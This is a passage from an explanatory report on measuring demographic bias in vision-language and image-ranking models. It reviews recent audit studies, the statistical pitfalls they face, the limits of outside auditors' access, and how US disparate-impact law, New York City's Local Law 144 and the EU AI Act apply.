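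Their bias score is the number of traits, out of 100, for which the answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored at least 98. A trait counts if the difference is significant for any one of the five wordings. If the five tests were independent, $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 percent, of the traits would count even for an unbiased model. With thousands of photographs, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the high scores don't show that the differences were large. Reporting the size of the gap for each wording is more informative.

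The order of the answers can matter too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models that choose between written options. Swapping two options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of a model's choices. The tests used only text, but an auditor who shows a model pictures A and B faces the same risk and should ask in both orders.

Some models refuse to answer many of the questions in bias tests. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 questions from each of four earlier bias tests. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent. When few answers remain, they can mislead, especially if the model refuses more often for one group than for another.

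Hirota and colleagues avoided refusals by attaching a photograph as if it showed the user, then asking for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. All 20 models they tested responded differently to different groups. For example, the models wrote more stories about mechanics for male users and more about nurses for female users. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference between stories for women and men was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for the worst model. Some of this difference is chance, since two sets of 500 stories would never have the same mix of jobs. The test also measures how a model responds to its user, which may differ from how it assesses a stranger in a photograph.

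### Social perception in CLIP

Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 images from Liang and colleagues' set of synthetic faces, which vary in sex, racial appearance, age, smiling, lighting and pose.

The phrases contained adjectives from psychological theories of how people judge strangers, as in "a photo of a friendly person". Even with the neutral phrase "a photo of a person", Asian women had the highest similarity and Black men the lowest. The researchers therefore subtracted the neutral similarity:

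$$\Delta\cos = \cos(\mathbf{i}, \mathbf{t}_{\text{friendly}}) - \cos(\mathbf{i}, \mathbf{t}_{\text{neutral}})$$

To compare the attributes, the researchers repeatedly drew two images that differed in only one attribute and recorded how far apart the results were. Smiling made more difference than age, and lighting made about as much difference as age (p = 0.06). They describe the effects of expression, lighting and pose as comparable to those of age, sex and race. The largest differences were between faces of the same sex and race.

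A bigger smile raised a face's similarity to positive words and lowered its similarity to negative ones. Lighting and pose mostly moved both similarities in the same direction. A face in unusual light matched both "friendly" and "unfriendly" less well, so lighting can change CLIP's scores considerably without making them more favourable to the person overall.

The comparison between attributes depends on how much each one changed. Two images in a smiling pair had to differ by a minimum amount on the generator's scale, while those in a sex pair belonged to different categories. A wider range of smiles could have increased the effect of smiling, and a narrower one could have made it smaller than the effect of age.

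Black women's faces had the lowest similarity to words for competence of any group when smiling least, and the highest when smiling most. Their similarity to these words also fell steeply with age. The age patterns for Black women were not apparent in two collections of real photographs totaling more than 50,000 pictures. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid them. That is plausible, but the patterns could also come from the way the generator renders older Black women. The researchers checked that the synthetic and real faces had similar overall statistics, which makes a general problem with the generator less likely but can't rule out one that affects a single group. They tested only one version of CLIP.

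### FOCUS and REFLECT

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose eight real photographs each of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. They used an image editor to change only the face, producing ten versions of each photograph that covered five racial groups and two sexes. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, has 480 images. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2 a set of tasks called REFLECT.

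In the first task, the researchers showed a model two versions of one photograph and asked who probably earned more, who was better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. They showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19 percent of the pairs, mostly because the model refused to answer. For the question about approaching someone, they discarded 35 percent.

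If the face made no difference, each group would win about half of its comparisons with any other group. The table shows how far win rates were from 50% on average, in percentage points, for the four models with reported results. The highest possible value is 50.

| Model | Earns more | Better educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 42.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 22.1 |
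| Llama 3.2 | 39.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

A value of 41.8 means that one group typically beat the other about 92 percent of the time. The models tended to choose men as higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women lost nearly all of theirs against some groups. For education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

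These figures look dramatic partly because of the format. A model that estimates that one person earns a dollar more than the other has to give the same answer as one that estimates a difference of $50,000. The models were also instructed to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if this meant repeating stereotypes. A model that can reproduce a stereotype when instructed to, but would never act on it otherwise, could therefore produce the same results.

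The second task showed one picture at a time and asked for a salary bracket or level of education, without mentioning society's views. DeepSeek-VL2 kept giving the same answer, but the four models whose answers varied enough to analyse all placed men in higher salary brackets on average. Most non-white groups were assigned lower salaries than white people. For education, GPT-5 favoured women, although it had tended to choose men in the paired comparisons.

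In the third task, the models recommended a salary for a job applicant based on a short biography, with the portrait attached. With 50 biographies for each occupation, this gave 24,000 combinations. The researchers published significance tests for three models:

| Model | Race, all occupations | Sex, all occupations | Occupations with a significant race effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.133 | 6 of 6 |
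| GPT-5 | p = 0.055 | p = 0.349 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | p = 0.470 | p = 0.082 | 3 of 6 |

For GPT-5, Chen and colleagues ran 18 tests within occupations, covering race, sex and their combination. Only one was significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. GPT-5 gave lopsided answers when forced to guess who earned more, but there is little evidence that the face changed the salary it recommended once it had a biography. The researchers put more weight on the average gaps, which they say persist when everything but the face is the same. They rightly note that a few very high salaries and opposite effects in different occupations can keep the tests from detecting real differences, but the same problems also make the average gaps less reliable.

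The surroundings in a photograph also matter. The researchers compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with those on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary. Gemini's salary answers for Middle Eastern people differed from its overall answers about twelve times as much on VisBias as on FOCUS, and those for Black people differed about five times as much. But its education answers for Black people differed more on FOCUS, so controlling the background doesn't always shrink a disparity.

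The researchers also repeated the second task with a different image editor, using 12 of the photographs. Gemini's gap between women and men had the same direction with both editors in only half of the comparisons, as expected by chance. GPT-5's salary gap had the same direction in every comparison. This is a weak test because it used only two photographs per occupation, but it suggests caution about the smaller gaps.

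### Skin tone and image-ranking models

Xu's August 2026 audit tested the image-ranking models LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Xu changed one attribute at a time, making the skin lighter or darker in small steps on 54 synthetic and 210 real faces, and used the regression with a term for editing artifacts.

Xu also simulated a common use of these models by using each one to pick the best of four candidate images. The chosen image could show darker skin than average because of which candidates were available, so Xu subtracted the result of choosing at random. The table shows the remaining shift in skin tone, in degrees on a scale used in dermatology. A shift of 26 degrees is about one step on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

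| Model | Synthetic faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 26.1° darker | 0.2° lighter (not significant) |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPSv2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | 0.2° darker (not significant) | 1.3° darker (not significant) |

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore both gave the unedited photograph nearly the highest score and gave lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. When Xu changed the brightness of everything except the skin, the penalty was 0.81 times as large as for changing the skin with LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times as large with PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Skin tone itself therefore doesn't seem to have caused most of the penalty. An auditor who tested only synthetic faces would have concluded that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favours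 darker skin.

"Fidelity" is too broad a name for it, though. LAION-Aesthetics penalised blurring about six times as much as it penalised changes in skin tone, but PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores. HPSv2 showed no such penalty for any edit.

The effects that remained after accounting for fidelity were small. LAION-Aesthetics scored lighter edits of real faces slightly higher than darker ones. On synthetic faces, the difference was reversed and more than six times as large. With the artifact term in the regression, only PickScore still had a significant link between skin tone and score on real faces, with darker skin scoring higher. HPSv2 was the only model whose response differed reliably between racial groups, but with just 30 faces per group, the audit could easily have missed moderate differences in the other models.

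### How choosing the best image amplifies a difference

HPSv2's scores barely changed with skin tone, yet selecting the images it scored highest shifted the average skin tone by 4.3 degrees. This can happen because the highest-scoring image is selected even when its score is only slightly higher than the others.

Suppose a ranking model gives pictures of men an average of $\delta$ more than pictures of women, and that all other differences between pictures vary the scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the scores follow a bell curve and there is one picture of each, the man's picture wins with probability

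$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.10$, the man wins 56 percent of the time. If the pictures are nearly identical apart from the person's sex, $\sigma$ might be only 0.01, and the man then wins 92 percent of the time. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases.

More candidates also increase the effect, because the winner comes from the top of the range, where a small advantage matters more. With 50 pictures of each sex and $\sigma = 0.10$, a man wins about 62 percent of the time instead of 56 percent.

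Some systems also repeatedly adjust an image to raise its score. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested this with prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", starting from images of people of different races. Of the people who had not looked white at the start, software classified 89 percent as white after optimisation for HPS, 76 percent after optimisation for ImageReward and 36 percent after optimisation for CLIP. People who had looked white at the start were nearly always still classified as white.

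Filtering by a score can have a similar effect on training data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a collection of about 1.2 billion images that LAION-Aesthetics had rated at least 4.5. Only about one in 2,000 reached 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use to select high-quality images. Captions in this smaller set mentioned women more often than captions in the whole collection did, and mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people less often. This doesn't show that LAION-Aesthetics responds to a person's sex, since pictures with "woman" in the caption may more often be professional portraits. Whatever the reason, a generator trained on the selected images learns from that mix of people.

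### Comparing the results

All the studies found that these systems respond to how people look, and that the measured response can depend heavily on other factors. It varied with expression and lighting in CLIP, with the task in REFLECT, and with whether the faces were synthetic in Xu's audit. These results can't be used to rank the systems by bias, because a difference in similarity can't be converted into a win rate, a salary or a shift in skin tone.

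Studies of the same models can measure different things. *Bias at the End of the Score* found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked white people highest, while Xu found little consistent preference for lighter skin. Both findings can be right, because the first study compared faces that also differed in features and hair, while Xu changed only the brightness of the skin. Xu's test can't show whether an unedited photograph of a Black person scores lower than one of a white person.

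The choice of baseline causes another mismatch. *Bias at the End of the Score* used some of the same synthetic faces as Hausladen and colleagues and found that CLIP generally ranked Black people last. Hausladen and colleagues subtracted each face's similarity to "a photo of a person", which was lowest for Black men. Subtracting this baseline makes sense for studying which traits CLIP associates with a face. But an image search that ranks pictures by raw similarity doesn't subtract it, so Black men could still appear lower in the results.

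## What outside auditors can see and what the law asks for

Researchers can compute any score from an open model such as CLIP, but an auditor of a company's hiring tool or photo service gets only what the company chooses to return. A court or regulator may also want a number that the auditor can't measure.

### Levels of access

An auditor who brings labelled photographs can measure more as the company reveals more:

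| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can measure | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | Selection rates, error rates, flip rates | Score sensitivity, calibration, results at other thresholds |
| The top few labels, with confidence | How often each label appears | Score changes for labels that drop off the list |
| Every score | Score sensitivity, logit changes, calibration, flip rates at any threshold, LIME and SHAP | Gradients and internal activations |
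| The model's internals | Also gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV | Removal importance, unless the company also shares its training data |

An auditor who sees only decisions can still learn more than the flip rate. They can add makeup to a face in small steps and note when the decision changes. If it changes after a lighter edit for women than for men, the detector may be more sensitive to makeup on women, or the women's scores may have started closer to the threshold. The auditor needs the scores to distinguish these explanations.

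Even an auditor with full access to the network's weights needs suitable photographs to estimate error rates, because the weights contain no record of who uses the product.

### Scores that vanish below a cut-off

The image-tagging services that Joo and Kärkkäinen tested returned a confidence for a label only when they judged it present. Suppose a service hides every score below 0.55, and an auditor adds makeup to four faces:

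| Face | True score before | True score after | True change | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | nothing, then nothing |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | nothing, then 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70, then 0.80 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90, then 0.94 |

The true score sensitivity is 0.11. An auditor who counts missing scores as zero gets 0.185, because face B seems to jump from 0 to 0.60. Dropping the incomplete pairs gives 0.07, since only the two faces with high scores remain. Averaging whatever scores the service returns is the worst method, because the average falls from 0.80 before the edit to 0.78 after it. Makeup then seems to lower the score, although it raised the scores of all four faces.

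When missing scores count as zero, the error in the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{appears}} f(x_i) - \sum_{\text{disappears}} f(x'_i) - \sum_{\text{hidden twice}} \bigl(f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first sum covers faces whose score rises past the cut-off, the second covers faces whose score falls below it, and the third covers faces whose score stays hidden. Here the error is (0.50 − 0.20)/4 = 0.075. The error can also create a false difference between groups. If more women than men start just below the cut-off, the same small rise will look much larger for women.

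A hidden score must lie between 0 and 0.55, so the auditor can calculate limits on the true sensitivity. For these four faces, the limits are −0.09 and 0.32. That range is too wide to be useful, which is a good reason to count how often the label appears instead, as Joo and Kärkkäinen did. Some services let customers lower the cut-off, and an auditor using one should do so before collecting data.

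A service that returns only its ten highest-scoring labels causes a similar problem. Adding glasses to a face may replace "smiling" with "eyewear" on the list, even if the score for "smiling" hasn't changed.

### Labels and models that change

In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service began labelling people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google said that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that estimated emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had another year. Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes the world to blind people.

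Withdrawing a label prevents customers from misusing it and outsiders from testing it. Nobody can now repeat Gender Shades on Microsoft's public service. The network behind a service may still respond to signs of gender when it chooses other labels. An auditor can test for that without a gender label, as Joo and Kärkkäinen did.

Companies can also replace the whole model without notice. Suppose an auditor scores the original photographs in March and the edited ones in April, and an update in between raises every score by 0.05. The auditor will wrongly attribute that increase to the edit. Sending both versions of each face within minutes of each other, in random order, largely prevents this error. The auditor can also resend a fixed set of unedited photographs every day. Most updates will cause a sudden shift in their scores.

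Companies can also give misleading explanations or misleading answers to an audit, so a company's own account of its system is weaker evidence than tests that an independent auditor designed and ran. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, provides for fines when companies supervised by the EU's AI Office send it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That rule doesn't cover answers to journalists or academics.

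### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* defines disparate impact as disproportionate harm to a protected group from policies that look neutral, even if nobody intended the harm.

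A paired-image audit resembles evidence of disparate treatment, because it compares how a system treats two people who differ in one respect. But disparate treatment usually requires intent. A classifier has none, and an employer may have bought a hiring tool without knowing that it gives feminine faces lower scores. The law is unsettled on whether using such a tool is disparate treatment. A small change in score may also not change any hiring decision.

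Another difficulty is that an auditor edits makeup or a jawline, and neither is the same as a person's sex. US law narrows this gap because decisions based on sex stereotypes can count as sex discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1989, in a case where the accounting firm Price Waterhouse had held back a woman's promotion to partner and a colleague had advised her to wear makeup and have her hair styled. A hiring tool that scores women lower when they wear no makeup might therefore be open to a similar complaint.

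Group rates resemble evidence of disparate impact, but the law mainly compares how often each group is successful, whereas audits of classifiers often compare errors. Imagine a hiring tool that selects 80 percent of suitable applicants and 10 percent of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 700 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 240 |
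| Unsuitable and selected | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |

The tool satisfies equalized odds, but the women's selection rate is 0.69 times the men's. The Uniform Guidelines, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests, generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Conversely, a tool can select equal shares of women and men while making far more mistakes about one sex. Photographs of politicians or celebrities are poor evidence about the people who applied for a particular job.

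An unequal selection rate isn't automatically illegal. The employer can argue that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Attribute tests can be useful at this stage, even though the claim is about groups. If glasses or the background change the scores, the employer will find it harder to argue that the tool measures only what the job needs.

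### US federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration has largely abandoned disparate impact. A 2025 executive order told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for programmes that receive federal money (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did the same for lending in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

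The change also affects employment law. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Justice Department issued an opinion on June 9, 2026 on Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The department considers the employment commission's rules unconstitutional where they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to likely intent. The commission has since sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

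Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the law in 1991 and the opinion is neither a statute nor a court ruling, as the National Law Review points out. HR Law Watch notes that state and local laws also still apply. In housing, disparate-impact claims are still available under a Supreme Court ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, although the housing department has proposed rescinding its own regulations on them.

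Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the Federal Trade Commission's view that discrimination claims that don't require proof of intent effectively force companies to make decisions based on race. Some ways of equalising group rates would involve such decisions. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so an employer can't repair a biased interview tool by lowering the threshold for women. But the employer could stop the tool from scoring hair or backgrounds, which would apply the same rule to everyone. To find such a repair, the employer needs to know what causes the gap as well as how large it is.

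According to the National Law Review's reading of the June opinion, group rates can still be used to identify practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. An auditor has a better case with both a large gap between groups and evidence that changing only the face changes the decision than with either result alone.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection methods affect each race and sex, measured by the rate at which each group is selected. Federal law doesn't require employers to edit applicants' photographs or rank the attributes that influence a tool.

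### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is more specific. Employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

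$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}$$

If the software selects people, $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that it selects. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. If the software gives scores, $r_g$ is the share of the group that scores above the sample's median score.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women get an interview, and the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25.

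Small groups make the ratio unstable. If a tool selects 50 of 100 people in one group and 8 of 20 in another, the smaller group's ratio is 0.80, and one fewer selection would lower it to 0.70. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it can mean that auditors report no ratio for the people most likely to be missing from the training data.

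The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require attribute tests or feature rankings. If a video-interview tool penalised headscarves, the audit could miss it, because the law doesn't require comparing scores by religion. Anyone who suspected this would have to run a separate paired test.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a limit on the gap between groups.

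This duty is about data, so it fits an audit of a photo collection more closely than an audit of scores. Lafargue and colleagues cite the Act as a reason for their audits of face collections. But a balanced collection can still produce a classifier with unequal error rates.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to cover accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, and the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory effects. The provider must therefore report group rates, but it chooses most of the details. The documentation must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a feature ranking, but "parameters" could mean attributes of a person or technical settings, and the annex doesn't mention a ranking method. It doesn't require attribute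 tests, although a provider could use them to assess discriminatory effects.

Technical standards could settle some of this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The delay was one reason the duties were postponed. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and certain biometric systems, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore sell a face-analysis tool in 2027 and never have to meet these requirements if it leaves the design largely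 unchanged.

Many of the classifiers in the best-known audits wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by "sensitive or protected attributes". The European Commission says that merely observing a smile isn't emotion recognition, for example when a broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile. A smile detector does fall under emotion recognition if someone uses it to infer feelings, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*. The Act already bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

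The Commission also says that software that infers only age or gender isn't high-risk biometric categorisation, because data-protection law doesn't class these attributes as sensitive. This is a narrow reading of "sensitive or protected", since EU equality law protects people from discrimination based on age or sex. On this reading, the testing duties don't apply to a gender classifier like those in Gender Shades unless a company sells it for another listed purpose, such as hiring.

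### Sensitive data and outside auditors in the EU

To compare error rates by race, an auditor needs to know people's race, but EU data-protection law normally restricts the use of such information. Article 4a of the amended Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026 it has also covered companies that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The article explicitly does not oblige these newly covered groups to test.

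The company may use sensitive data only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must protect the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The condition on synthetic data could push companies towards generated faces, which reveal nothing about a real person's race. But a company would have good grounds to object, because Xu's audit of image-ranking models produced different results on synthetic and real faces, and a company can't use generated faces to measure the error rate among its actual customers.

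The company also must not give other parties access to the sensitive data. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on the company to calculate the group rates honestly. The auditor could instead use a dataset such as FHIBE, whose participants gave their consent, although they may differ from the company's customers.

Public bodies that enforce equality law have stronger powers. They can obtain a system's documentation through the national authority that supervises the market, which must request it from the company if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a high-risk system has broken the law, an equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests. It could request a comparison of error rates or a paired-image test, depending on the complaint. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) is a guide to these powers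 for equality bodies.
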